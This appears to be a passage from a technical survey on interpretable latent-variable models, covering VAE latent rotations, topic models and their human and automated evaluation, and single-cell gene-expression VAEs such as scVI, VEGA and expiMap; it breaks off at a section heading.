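If many scrambled versions of a latent space fit the data equally well, a researcher can use labels to choose one that people can understand. Adel, Ghahramani and Weller (2018), in *Discovering Interpretable Representations for Both Deep Generative and Discriminative Models*, did this with VAEs that were already trained. They define interpretability as a simple relationship to something we can understand. Their method uses a few images with labels, such as the digit and its stroke thickness, to learn a reversible transformation of the latent space that makes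 the labels depend linearly on the new variables. Because the transformation is reversible, it loses no information and the original decoder works as well as before.

Knowing what form the answer must take can serve the same purpose as labels. Biroli and colleagues trained a VAE on snapshots of a Hopfield network, a physics model in which 64 units, each either $+1$ or $-1$, tend to settle near one of four stored patterns. If the VAE has fitted the data, the slopes of its decoder with respect to the latent variables give the stored patterns multiplied by an unknown rotation. Because the researchers knew what kind of model had produced the data, they knew that every entry of a stored pattern must be $+1$ or $-1$. Almost every rotation produces other values, so they looked for the rotation that gave only $+1$ and $-1$, and recovered all four patterns without an error.

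The most direct approach is to set some latent variables equal to measured quantities during training. Ross, Zhao and Reddy (2026), in *Data-Driven Generation of Neutron Star Equations of State Using Variational Autoencoders*, did so for neutron stars, the extremely dense remains of exploded stars. Their data are curves rather than images. Each is an equation of state, which relates the pressure inside the star to its density, and they describe it by 107 numbers. The curves come from a theoretical model with ten parameters, and the VAE compresses them into three latent variables. One is tied to the largest mass a star can have without collapsing, another to the radius of a star 1.4 times as massive as the Sun, and the third is free. The training objective adds a term for the two tied variables:

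$$\text{loss} = \text{reconstruction error} + \kappa \cdot \text{error in mass and radius} + \eta \cdot \text{KL penalty}.$$

Ross and colleagues chose $\kappa = 2$ and $\eta = 0.001$. When they decoded a curve and calculated the star's maximum mass and radius from it, these values differed from the tied latent variables by about 0.10% and 0.15% on average.

Ross and colleagues then changed one latent variable at a time. Raising the maximum mass made matter stiffer at high densities, as physicists would expect, because a heavier star needs more pressure to hold it up. Changing the radius mainly affected lower densities. The free variable altered the curve mostly at the lowest densities, near the boundary between the star's core and its crust. Training did not assign it this role, so they had to infer the role from the decoded curves. They also caution that low error alone does not show that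 the individual latent variables are interpretable.

A tied variable such as the maximum mass has a definite meaning, but the effect of raising it depends on what else is held fixed. In the test data, the free variable changes smoothly with both mass and radius, and a KL weight of 0.001 does little to prevent this. Another training run might find a free variable that changes with mass in a different way, and raising the mass while holding that variable constant would then produce a somewhat different series of curves. Maximum mass and radius are also strongly correlated across the theoretical stars (0.81), so changing one without the other soon leads to combinations that are rare in the training data.

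## Topic models of text

A topic model finds recurring themes in a collection of documents and provides a list of words for each theme. By contrast, the latent variables of an image VAE mean little to people until a decoder turns them into pictures. Social scientists and historians use topic models to sort more text than they could read, so the themes have to make sense to people. Researchers have repeatedly tested whether they do.

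### How LDA generates a document

Blei, Ng and Jordan introduced latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) in 2003, and it became the most widely used topic model. It assumes that a collection has $K$ topics, each of which is a probability distribution $\beta_k$ over the whole vocabulary. A document arises in two steps:

1. Draw the document's topic proportions, $\theta_d$, from a Dirichlet distribution. Each draw is a list of $K$ nonnegative numbers that sum to one.
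2. For each word, draw a topic from $\theta_d$, then draw the word itself from that topic's distribution.

Averaging over the choice of topic gives the probability of a word:

$$p(w \mid \theta_d) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta_{dk}\,\beta_{kw}.$$

Suppose an article about hospital budgets is 70% health and 30% finance, and the word "cost" has a probability of 0.002 in the health topic and 0.01 in the finance topic. The probability that a given word in the article is "cost" is $0.7 \cdot 0.002 + 0.3 \cdot 0.01 = 0.0044$. Finance contributes 0.003 of this, so an occurrence of "cost" has a 68% chance of coming from the finance topic, even though most of the article is about health.

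Fitting the model reverses this process, inferring the topics, each document's topic proportions and the topic behind each word from the words alone. The exact posterior is intractable, so people use variational inference or Gibbs sampling. Gibbs sampling repeatedly redraws each word's topic given the current topics of all the other words.

Most of LDA's assumptions about language are false. Because LDA draws each word separately, "the bank sued the hospital" and "the hospital sued the bank" are equally probable. All documents share one set of topics, so a medical article from 1990 draws on the same vocabulary as one from 2020. With the usual Dirichlet prior, topics have no tendency to occur together, so an article about elections is no more likely to discuss taxes than baseball. The user also has to choose $K$ in advance. A more realistic assumption is that every occurrence of a word has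 its own topic, which lets "bank" come from a finance topic in one place and a river topic in another. A document generated by LDA would be a jumble of words, but readers can often tell what a text is about without knowing the order of its words.

People can read a topic from its most probable words because each probability is the word's expected share of the text drawn from that topic. If "patient" has a probability of 0.02, about one in fifty words drawn from the topic will be "patient". Proportions and probabilities are never negative, so topics can only add to one another, whereas in factor analysis one factor can cancel the contribution of another. This also removes much of the freedom to rotate the latent variables, since rotating them would usually produce negative probabilities. The list of top words is still only a summary, since ten words with a probability of 0.02 each make up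 only a fifth of the topic.

LDA's structure and parameters are therefore readable, but a person still has to decide what each topic stands for. *ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a study of how donations affect politicians' speeches. A researcher might reasonably name the same topic "healthcare" or "medical research", and the study's conclusions would depend on which name they chose.

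### What neural topic models change

Most neural topic models are VAEs for word counts, in which a recognition network infers each document's topic proportions. Their topics are as readable as those of earlier topic models.

Some models also change how topics combine, which matters more for interpretability. In ProdLDA, each topic is a list of unrestricted word scores. The model averages the scores of a document's topics before converting them into probabilities, which amounts to multiplying the topics, whereas LDA averages them. Suppose "oven" has a probability of 0.1 in a food topic and 0.0001 in a law topic. In a document that is half food and half law, LDA gives "oven" a probability of about 0.05. ProdLDA gives it $\sqrt{0.1 \cdot 0.0001} \approx 0.003$, before rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. The top words of the food topic are then a poor guide to the words in a document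 that is only partly about food. Dieng therefore does not regard ProdLDA's parameters as interpretable topics.

Other systems use pretrained language models. The contextualized topic model is a VAE whose recognition network also receives a document embedding, a vector that a language model computes to summarise the text. BERTopic clusters document embeddings and then describes each cluster by words that are common inside it and rare elsewhere. It has no generative process.

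Dieng's TopicRNN restores word order to topic models. A recurrent neural network processes the text one word at a time and predicts each word from those before it. A latent vector for the whole document adjusts the prediction, except when the next word is a stop word such as "the" or "of". Dieng measured predictions by perplexity. A perplexity of 112 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 112 equally likely words. On newspaper text, adding the document vector lowered perplexity from 225 to 172 when the network had 10 hidden units, but only from 125 to 112 when it had 300. The document vector, which is the interpretable part of the model, contributed less when the network was stronger, and the extreme form of this tendency is latent-variable collapse.

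### Topics as points among words

The embedded topic model (ETM), which Dieng also developed, averages topics as LDA does but gets each topic's probabilities from vectors. Every word $v$ has an embedding $\rho_v$, and words that people use in similar contexts have similar embeddings. Every topic has a vector $\alpha_k$ in the same space. The probability of a word in a topic is a softmax of inner products:

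$$\beta_{kv} = \frac{\exp(\rho_v^\top \alpha_k)}{\sum_{v'} \exp(\rho_{v'}^\top \alpha_k)}.$$

In a small example, the vocabulary has three words with two-dimensional embeddings: "opera" at $(2, 0)$, "concert" at $(1, 1)$ and "tax" at $(-1, 1)$. A music topic has the vector $(1, 0.5)$.

| Word | Inner product with the topic | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| opera | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.59 |
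| concert | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.36 |
| tax | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.05 |

Suppose "soprano" never occurs in the documents, but its embedding, $(2, 0.5)$, is known from other text. Its inner product with the topic is 2.25, so adding it to the vocabulary makes it the topic's most probable word, with probability 0.43. LDA has no comparable way to relate a word to its topics when the word is missing from the documents.

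The disadvantage is that words with almost the same embedding must have similar probabilities in every topic. If "Democrat" and "Republican" have similar embeddings because they occur in similar sentences, the model cannot easily represent a topic that is mainly about one party.

People cannot read the vectors directly. Rotating all the word and topic vectors together leaves every inner product unchanged, so the topic's second coordinate of 0.5 means nothing on its own. With 50 topics, 15,000 words and 300-dimensional vectors, the ETM would have 15,000 coordinates for its topics and 4.5 million for its words, while LDA would have about 750,000 word probabilities. But the probabilities $\beta_{kv}$ that the ETM computes from its vectors are ordinary topics, which people can read as they read LDA's.

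The ETM replaces the Dirichlet distribution over topic proportions with a softmax of Gaussian variables, so that the reparameterisation trick works. Dieng trained it with a recognition network on newsgroup posts and on 1.8 million articles from *The New York Times*. To measure predictive fit, Dieng split each test document in half, inferred the topic proportions from the first half and computed the log-likelihood of the second. LDA predicted worst in almost every setting. On the newspaper articles, a neural model with unconstrained latent variables predicted best, but one of its main topics was "spratt, tabitha, mccorkle, cheetos, vols". Among the models with readable topics, the ETM predicted best. Its topics included "game, team, season, coach, play". Dieng also counts LDA's topics as interpretable, though one of them, "time, day, back, good, long", seems hard to interpret.

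Dieng scored the topics with two automated measures. Topic coherence checks whether a topic's top ten words tend to occur in the same documents. It averages the normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI, of all 45 pairs. If $a$ and $b$ are the shares of documents that contain each of two words, and $c$ is the share that contain both, then

$$\text{NPMI} = \frac{\ln c - \ln a - \ln b}{-\ln c}.$$

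If two words each occur in 1% of documents and occur together in 0.5%, their normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) is $\ln 50 / \ln 200 \approx 0.74$. If they occur independently, it is zero. Topic diversity is the share of distinct words in the combined list of every topic's top 25 words. Dieng et al. multiply NPMI by topic diversity to get topic quality.

In one test, Dieng left all the stop words in the newspaper articles. LDA put stop words in almost every topic and scored 0.13 for coherence and 0.14 for diversity, giving a quality of 0.018. The ETM, using embeddings fitted beforehand, put the stop words in their own topics and scored 0.18 for coherence and 0.22 for diversity, giving a quality of 0.040. A version of ProdLDA with the same kind of embeddings had the most diverse topics, at 0.53, but a coherence of only 0.03.

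The results are more mixed for a version of the ETM whose topics change over time. In debates at the United Nations, for instance, its climate topic moves from the ozone layer in the 1990s to global warming. Dieng compared it with dynamic LDA on three collections (lower perplexity is better):

| Collection | Perplexity, LDA | Perplexity, ETM | Coherence, LDA | Coherence, ETM | Diversity, LDA | Diversity, ETM |
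|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN debates | 2,394 | 1,971 | 0.132 | 0.121 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| *Science* articles | 3,601 | 4,206 | 0.239 | 0.230 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Computational linguistics papers | 4,324 | 4,121 | 0.143 | 0.163 | 0.59 | 0.83 |

Dieng says the dynamic ETM predicts better than LDA on all three collections, but LDA has the better figures on *Science*. The ETM has higher topic quality on all three, and on two of them this is entirely because its topics overlap less.

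### Finding the word that does not belong

Perplexity measures none of the three kinds of transparency, and in 2009 Jonathan Chang and colleagues showed that it can be misleading. In their word-intrusion test, people see several of a topic's most probable words and an intruder, a word that is improbable in that topic but probable in another. For example, most people would pick out "casualties" from "painting, paintings, casualties, painter, literary, poems". If people can't find the intruder, the topic probably has no theme they recognise.

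Chang and colleagues used articles from *The New York Times* and Wikipedia. People found the intruder word in LDA's topics about 80% of the time, but they sometimes found it less often in the topics of models that predicted unseen documents better. The test measures whether a topic's parameters are readable, in the sense that its word list suggests a theme, but not whether the documents assigned to the topic have that theme. A companion test, in which people pick which of several topics does not belong to a document, comes closer to measuring this.

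Tests on people are expensive, so researchers settled on an automated substitute, NPMI, which had agreed reasonably well with human judgements of older models. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) reviewed 40 papers on neural topic models. All 40 claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, but none had tested this with people.

They then ran the missing experiment with LDA, the ETM and the Dirichlet-VAE, a neural relative of ProdLDA. Each model produced 50 topics from Wikipedia and 50 from *The New York Times*, after the same amount of tuning. At least 15 crowdworkers judged each sampled topic, either by finding an intruder or by rating how related its words were on a three-point scale. The Dirichlet-VAE scored clearly highest on NPMI. People did slightly better at finding intruders in its topics but rated LDA's topics higher, and both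 differences were small. Across individual topics, the correlation between NPMI and human scores was mostly between 0.25 and 0.5. Even with the best automated measure, about a fifth of the significant differences between sets of topics corresponded to no meaningful difference in human judgement.

The topics on which NPMI and people disagreed most are revealing:

| Some of the topic's words | NPMI | Average rating (1–3) | Found the intruder |
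|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year, market | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
| city, mayor, state, new_york, officials | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

NPMI gives high scores to obscure words that almost always occur together. Crowdworkers said they knew the words in over 90% of cases for LDA and the ETM but in only 70% for the Dirichlet-VAE. Human tests can also miss meaningful topics. The bedroom topic has a definite meaning in this newspaper because it comes from property advertisements, but someone who sees only the words may not realise it.

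The ETM scored lowest on NPMI in this experiment, behind LDA, although Dieng had found it more coherent than LDA in the stop-word test. The two experiments used different text, prepared it differently, and fitted LDA with different algorithms. Dieng used variational inference, while Hoyle and colleagues used Gibbs sampling, which has a reputation for producing better topics. Part of the ETM's original advantage may therefore have come from fitting LDA with a weaker algorithm.

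Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, found a sharper conflict between automated coherence and human judgement in a specialised field. They fitted six kinds of topic model to 16,917 articles on the philosophy of science and collected almost 4,000 judgements from ten philosophy students. Top2Vec, which represents each topic by the words closest to the centre of a cluster of documents, had the highest automated coherence (0.72 to 0.80, depending on the number of topics), but the students found the intruder in its topics only 69% of the time, the lowest rate of the six. BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence (0.52 to 0.62) and the highest success rate (90%).

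Prouteau and colleagues also showed students eight words and asked whether they came from one topic or two. This tests whether people can tell the parameters of different topics apart. Top2Vec did best on this test, though it did worst on another human test. However, the students agreed with each other much less on this test than on the other, and the confidence intervals for individual models were wide on both.

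### Running the analysis twice

Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?*, started from how people use topic models. In their sample of studies from outside computer science, 94% used the topics as categories for people to interpret. If the categories change whenever someone reruns the analysis, it is hard to say what any of them means.

They compared LDA with four neural models on 14,000 Wikipedia articles and 32,000 summaries of bills from the US Congress, running each model ten times with different settings. To compare two runs, they paired each topic in one run with a topic in the other and measured the distance between their ranked word lists, from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common. They also checked whether the models grouped documents as people had, using the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for random groups and 1 for a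 perfect match. These are the averages with 50 topics and a vocabulary of 15,000 words:

| Model | Distance between runs, Wikipedia | Distance between runs, bills | Match with human categories, Wikipedia | Match with human categories, bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Contextualized topic model | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| SCHOLAR | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
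| SCHOLAR with distillation | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Dirichlet-VAE | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

(SCHOLAR is a VAE that can use information such as a document's date. The distilled version also learns from a language model.)

LDA had the most stable word lists by a wide margin. In one example, "storm", "tropical", "hurricane" and "winds" stayed near the top of its weather topic in every run examined, while the Dirichlet-VAE's closest equivalents varied and included words such as "rainfall", "landfall", "extratropical" and "dvorak". LDA also usually matched the human categories best, although the contextualized topic model or the Dirichlet-VAE sometimes did equally well on Wikipedia.

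Both tests concern what the latent variables stand for. Stability is only a precondition, since a model that returns the same useless topics every time is stable. Agreement with human categories is more direct evidence, though it penalises sensible groupings that the human labellers did not use. LDA was also less stable when Hoyle and colleagues compared the highest-ranked documents in each topic instead of the words. The distance between its runs rose to 0.70 on Wikipedia and 0.80 on the bills. Rerunning LDA could therefore produce a topic with familiar words but different top documents.

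Neural models did better when the settings stayed fixed and only the random starting point changed, but LDA remained ahead in most cases. Combining the ten runs helped every kind of model. Hoyle and colleagues clustered similar topics from different runs and averaged them, and the result matched human categories better than the median run in 97% of comparisons.

### Sorting bills with a topic model's help

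In *Improving the TENOR of Labeling*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2024) tested topic models as an aid to devising labels for a document collection and applying them. Their program groups documents by topic, shows each topic's keywords and suggests which document to label next. A classifier learns from the labels so far and predicts labels for the remaining documents. Li and colleagues scored these predictions against existing expert categories.

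They first replaced the human user with known labels and simulated 400 labelling decisions on the congressional bills and on newsgroup posts. The contextualized topic model gave the best results on both datasets. LDA was competitive with the ETM and BERTopic, and outperformed them on the newsgroups. The ranking by automated coherence was very different. On the newsgroups, the contextualized topic model had the lowest NPMI of the five models, −0.09, and BERTopic had the highest, 0.10.

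Sixty people then spent an hour each labelling bills, with 15 assigned to each of four conditions: no topic model, LDA, a version of LDA that takes the labels into account, and the contextualized topic model. This stage did not include the ETM or BERTopic, so the evidence that LDA matches them comes only from the simulation. The contextualized topic model again gave the best predictions, and its users reported relying on the keywords more than LDA's users did. A pilot with six experts, three per model, agreed with these results on two of three measures.

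Li and colleagues suggest that neural topics help because they are specific. An overly general list of words may work as a heading for a collection, but it gives little help in labeling an individual bill. This could explain why the contextualized topic model won here after losing to LDA in the stability study.

The experiment measures whether the latent variables carry useful information about human categories more than whether people understand those variables. The classifier received each document's topic proportions as input, so a topic model could raise the score without making anything easier to read. The simulation had no human readers. The users' ratings are better evidence about readability, but the groups did not differ significantly in their confidence in their own labels.

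### Language models as judges

Because people are slow and coherence scores are unreliable, researchers have begun to use large language models to judge topics. ProxAnn is the most careful attempt. A participant reads seven documents and 15 keywords from one topic, writes a label for it, scores seven more documents from 1 to 5 on how well they fit the label, and then ranks those seven. If the scores and ranking agree with the model's topic proportions, the latent variable stands for roughly what the participant thinks it does. The test therefore measures meaning more directly than word intrusion does.

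Hoyle and colleagues recruited at least four people to label each of 48 topics from LDA, the contextualized topic model and BERTopic, and to judge which documents fitted the topic. LDA did at least as well as the newer systems. On Wikipedia, chance-corrected agreement about which documents fitted was 0.71 for LDA, 0.55 for the contextualized topic model and 0.57 for BERTopic. On congressional bills, it was between 0.31 and 0.37 for all three.

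Documents can clarify what a topic is about. For example, one LDA topic from the bills had the keywords "act, consumer, credit, employee, card", which could easily suggest consumer finance. After reading the documents, most annotators wrote labels about protecting employees.

Six language models did the same tasks, and the best were statistically indistinguishable from an additional human annotator. This is a good result on Wikipedia, but it is weaker evidence of reliability on the bills. The human annotators often disagreed with each other there, so a model could match a typical annotator without being reliable.

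Tan and D'Souza (2025), in *Bridging the Evaluation Gap*, give more reason for caution, though they tested three fairly small models (Mistral, Llama and Qwen) and did not compare them with people. They planted an unrelated word such as "Shakespeare" in a topic and asked each model which words did not belong. The models flagged the planted word in 77% to 93% of cases, but an answer counted as correct even if it also flagged words that did belong. The models did worse at spotting a planted synonym. Mistral flagged it in only 37% of topics from newsgroup posts and 29% from agricultural papers, while Llama and Qwen flagged it in 74% to 84%.

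The language models' judgements of real topics were sometimes inconsistent. With 50 topics from the agricultural papers, Llama gave BERTopic the highest coherence rating of four topic models but also flagged the most misfit words in its topics. The language models also applied very different standards. When Tan and D'Souza asked which of a topic's ten words were irrelevant to a document assigned to it, Mistral rejected an average of 4.9 of BERTopic's words on the newsgroup posts and Qwen rejected 9.8. Qwen probably rejected so many because it tested whether each word applied to the individual document, which is a strict test for a list that summarises hundreds of documents.

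The three judges therefore measured different things under the same name. Coherence ratings and planted words test whether the parameters are readable, while the question about irrelevant words tests whether the latent variable describes its documents. Other uses of topic models need other criteria. *Proposing Topic Models and Evaluation Frameworks for Analyzing Associations with External Outcomes* (2026) analyses company reviews and has both people and a language model rate how specific each topic is and whether it takes a consistent positive or negative stance. A topic that mixed praise and complaints would be of little use for relating reviews to a company's leadership.

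Language models can also discover topics and describe each one in a phrase. Hoyle and colleagues left such systems out of the ProxAnn comparison because they lack the distributions over words and documents that other topic models provide or approximate, although their descriptions are easier to read. A researcher might immediately understand a category called "laws protecting employees" but would have no word probabilities to inspect. Whether a particular bill belonged in the category would depend on a language model whose parameters nobody can interpret.

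## Models of gene expression in single cells

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules from each gene in each cell. The counts form a table with a row for every cell and a column for every gene, much like the table of word counts used to fit a topic model. Biologists hope that latent variables fitted to such a table will correspond to gene programs, which are groups of genes that cells switch on together for a purpose such as dividing or fighting a virus.

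Tables of single-cell gene expression are large and consist mostly of zeros. *Interpretable factor models of single-cell RNA-seq via variational autoencoders* (Svensson, Gayoso and colleagues, 2020) uses a table of 125,775 cells from 411 mouse embryos, in which 11% of the entries are above zero. In another table, with almost two million cells, only 2% are. A zero may mean that the gene is off or that the sequencing missed its few molecules.

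### Counts, depth and batch

scVI, which Lopez and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a VAE whose observation model deals with this problem explicitly. It generates the count $y_{ng}$ of gene $g$ in cell $n$ in these steps:

$$z_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \ell_n \sim \text{LogNormal}, \qquad \mu_n = \text{softmax}\big(f(z_n, b_n)\big),$$

$$v_{ng} \sim \text{Gamma}(\theta_g, \mu_{ng}), \qquad y_{ng} \sim \text{Poisson}(\ell_n v_{ng}).$$

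Here $z_n$ is the state of the cell and $b_n$ is its observed batch, the laboratory run it came from. The decoder network $f$ turns them into $\mu_n$, each gene's expected share of the cell's RNA. The sequencing depth $\ell_n$ is roughly the number of molecules the machine captured from the cell. The gamma distribution, with shape $\theta_g$ and mean $\mu_{ng}$, lets counts vary more than a Poisson distribution alone would.

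Suppose a gene supplies 0.05% of a cell's RNA and the machine captures 10,000 molecules, so the expected count is 5. If the gene's shape parameter is 2, the variance is $5 + 5^2/2 = 17.5$ and the probability of a zero is $(2/7)^2 \approx 0.08$. If the machine captures only 1,000 molecules from another cell in the same state, the expected count is 0.5 and the probability of a zero is 0.64. scVI can put both cells at the same point in the latent space even though their counts differ.

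Depth, $\ell$, is also a latent variable, so the ELBO includes a second KL penalty for it, as *Synthetic single cell RNA sequencing data from small pilot studies* shows. *scSpecies* describes $z$ as capturing biological variation between cells and $\ell$ as capturing technical variation. The meaning of $\ell$ is fairly secure because an analyst can check the inferred depth against the cell's total count. The separation from biology isn't perfect, though, because large cells contain more RNA. Correcting for batch also removes real differences between patients if each batch comes from a different patient.

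None of this makes $f$ easier to interpret. One latent variable may raise a gene's expression in some cells and lower it in others. As with any VAE that has a standard Gaussian prior, the latent space can also be rotated without any change detectable from the data. Several groups have therefore kept the VAE but redesigned its decoder.

### A single linear layer

The simplest change is to replace the decoder network with a matrix. Svensson and colleagues call the result LDVAE, for linearly decoded VAE:

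$$f(z_n) = W z_n, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \mu_{ng} \propto \exp\Big(\sum_d w_{gd}\, z_{nd}\Big).$$

The weights are loadings, as in factor analysis. If $w_{gd} = 0.7$, raising latent variable $d$ by one unit doubles the expression of gene $g$ relative to a gene whose weight is zero. The recognition network stays deep because it is used only for inference.

In a model with 20 latent variables, fitted to the smaller embryo dataset, variable 2 had large loadings for *Pou5f1* and *Tdgf1*. Both genes matter in the epiblast, the tissue that gives rise to the body of the embryo. Variable 17 had large loadings for the beta-globin genes, which red blood cells use to make haemoglobin. These programs make biological sense, but biologists could name them only because they already knew what the genes do.

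The ordinary VAE reconstructed the data better than any of the four versions of LDVAE. The linear decoder also has the same rotation problem as factor analysis. Svensson and colleagues tried a variant that largely avoids this problem by requiring a cell's latent values to be positive and sum to one, like the topic proportions of a document, but its reconstruction error was even higher.

### Connections copied from a pathway database

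With LDVAE a biologist still has to look at each list of genes and decide what to call it. VEGA, which Seninge, Anastopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *VEGA is an interpretable generative model for inferring biological network activity*, describe, reverses the order. Each latent variable gets its name before training from a database of pathways (sets of genes known to work together), and the decoder connects it only to the genes on that pathway's list:

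$$\hat{x} = (M \odot W)\,z, \qquad W \ge 0.$$

The entry $M_{gj}$ of the mask is 1 if the database lists gene $g$ in pathway $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\odot$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. With 674 pathways from the Reactome database and 6,998 genes, an unmasked decoder would have 4.7 million weights, and the mask removes most of them. Because the remaining weights can't be negative, a higher latent value always means more expression of the pathway's genes. A few extra unnamed latent variables connect to every gene and account for expression that the pathways don't explain.

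Seninge and colleagues found that masked designs performed slightly worse than a fully connected VAE. They acknowledge that the single-layer decoder limits what VEGA can generate. The main version of VEGA also lacks scVI's explicit treatment of counts because it works on normalised, log-transformed expression, although they show that a version for counts is possible.

The biological evidence comes mainly from 18,868 immune cells, some treated with interferon-beta, a protein that cells release during viral infections. The latent variable named after interferon signalling separated treated from untreated cells. Another, named after the breakdown of the amino acid tryptophan, changed with treatment only in innate immune cells, in line with earlier research. A standard statistical test for active pathways did not detect this effect.

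In a more convincing check on developing brain tissue, the variable for cell division correlated well ($R^2 = 0.64$) with *MKI67*, a standard marker of dividing cells that is not on that pathway's list. The model could not have produced this correlation simply by copying the gene's value into the variable through the decoder. The check therefore comes close to the outside measurement required for a latent node.

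Most of the other 673 variables have no such check. The mask determines which genes a variable can affect, but the expression of those genes may rise together for a reason unrelated to the pathway. Pathways can also overlap. If two share most of their genes, either variable can account for the same cells, and the Gaussian prior, which treats the variables as independent, favors using one and leaving the other unused. Seninge and colleagues randomly switch off latent variables during training so that the model keeps both.

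### Letting the data correct the lists

Pathway databases are incomplete, and VEGA's hard mask has no way to add a missing gene. expiMap, from Lotfollahi, Rybakov and colleagues (2023), in *Biologically informed deep learning to query gene programs in single-cell atlases*, can replace the mask with a penalty:

$$\alpha \sum_j \|W_{:,j}\|_2 \;+\; \gamma \sum_j \sum_{g \,\notin\, \text{pathway } j} |w_{gj}|.$$

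The $\gamma$ term penalizes, but does not forbid, weights that connect a variable to genes outside its list. The $\alpha$ term penalizes all of a pathway's weights together and can set the whole column to zero, which switches off pathways that don't help. expiMap keeps the negative binomial distribution for counts that scVI's gamma and Poisson steps produce.

Lotfollahi and colleagues measured the loss in performance by how well expiMap combined datasets from different laboratories while keeping cell types apart, rather than by likelihood. Across five tissues, expiMap was competitive with scVI on the average of nine such scores. When they mapped new blood samples onto a reference atlas, expiMap was better than scVI at mixing untreated cells with healthy ones (0.68 against 0.47 for batch correction).

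They credit the interferon pathways for this. Retraining without the five pathways that responded most to interferon made the model mix treated and untreated cells incorrectly. This is decent evidence that the decoder needs some route to those genes, but it doesn't show that the routes have to be real pathways, because they didn't replace the removed gene sets with random ones of the same size.

In another experiment they removed the B cells (antibody-producing immune cells) and the main B-cell pathways from the reference data, then added one of the pathways back along with new data. The variable for B-cell receptor signalling ended up with 84 active genes, 66 of them from the pathway's official list. Nine of the other 18 were known B-cell markers. A variable with no gene list learned the interferon response, whose pathways they had also removed. These are good results, but a soft mask makes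 a variable's name a less accurate description of its genes, since more than a fifth of those under the B-cell label came from outside the pathway.

Lotfollahi and colleagues also report some new biological findings. In myeloid cells, a group of immune cells, expiMap linked interferon treatment to amino acid metabolism, a direct connection that they say nobody had reported. In insulin-producing cells from mice with a form of diabetes, they found raised activity in two pathways, one that responds to badly folded proteins and one that attaches sugars to proteins. The two pathways' scores had a correlation of 0.93, so almost any evidence for one label would support the other equally well.

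### Learned sparsity and anchor genes

Suppose there is no trustworthy database, or the effects of the latent variables really are nonlinear. Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, keep the neural decoder but give each gene $j$ its own vector of switches, $w_j$:

$$x_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(f(w_j \odot z_i)_j,\ \sigma_j^2\big).$$

If $w_j = (1, 0, 0)$, only the first latent variable can affect gene $j$, however complicated $f$ is. The prior draws most switches from a narrow distribution around zero and the rest from a wide one, and training determines which connections remain. A reader can see from the matrix of switches which latent variables affect a gene, but the shape of the effect is encoded in the network.

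This sparse VAE comes with an identifiability theorem. The theorem requires no extra observed variable, unlike the one for the identifiable VAE for images, and it allows the latent variables to be correlated, as gene programs usually are. Its central assumption is that every latent variable has at least two anchor features, which are genes that depend on that variable alone and respond to it by the same curve. The anchor genes don't have to be known in advance.

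A linear example shows why anchors help. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ each have variance 1 and let their correlation be 0.6. Genes A and A′ both equal $z_1$ plus noise, gene B equals $z_2$ plus noise, and gene C equals $0.5 z_1 + 0.5 z_2$ plus noise. The covariance of A with each of the others is then

- 1 with A′, the other anchor for $z_1$,
- 0.8 with C, which depends on both variables,
- 0.6 with B, an anchor for $z_2$.

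With enough data, an analyst can identify A and A′ as a pair from the covariances. Once the anchors are known, each gives a noisy measurement of a single latent variable. A rotated model would make A depend on two latent variables, but A's switches allow only one.

Two further conditions carry this argument over to neural decoders. One restricts the network's weights so that two anchors for the same variable always covary more than an anchor and any other gene. The other requires each latent variable's variance to exceed its covariance with any other latent variable. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ were perfectly correlated, all three covariances above would be 1 and nothing would distinguish the anchors. Under these conditions, any two models that fit infinite data equally well have latent variables related by

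$$z_{k} = g_k(\tilde{z}_{k}), \qquad k = 1, \dots, K,$$

after reordering, where each $g_k$ is invertible. As with the identifiable VAE, this rules out mixing one variable with another.

Two genes in a real cell probably don't respond by exactly the same curve. *Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* (2026) lets the two responses differ by a constant factor, so one gene can produce three times as much RNA as the other. The proof uses correlations, which a constant factor doesn't affect. However, each anchor must always rise or always fall as its variable increases, which excludes a gene that is active only at intermediate levels. Both results assume Gaussian noise. They also assume that every program has two genes that take part in no other program, and whether this is true is a harder question.

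In the experiments of Moran and colleagues, the sparse VAE fit unseen data better than an ordinary VAE on both abstracts of scientific papers and film ratings. Its negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 245.0 against 252.6 on the abstracts and 170.9 against 175.9 on the ratings. But it takes more computation to train, because each step needs a separate pass through the decoder for every gene. Moran and colleagues also give no guarantee that training finds the solution the theorem describes. On artificial data, the model recovered the true variables less well once the correlation between them exceeded 0.4.

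The cell data give only weak evidence that the latent variables are meaningful. On 3,005 cells from the mouse cortex, a classifier that took these variables as input identified the cell type 95% of the time, compared with 94% for an ordinary VAE. This difference is smaller than the variation between runs. The test also measures only whether the variables carry information, which the ordinary VAE's variables evidently do too. The film ratings gave better evidence of meaning, with one variable tied most strongly to the science fiction films *The Fifth Element*, *Alien*, *Gattaca* and *Aliens*.

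### A linear summary alongside the network

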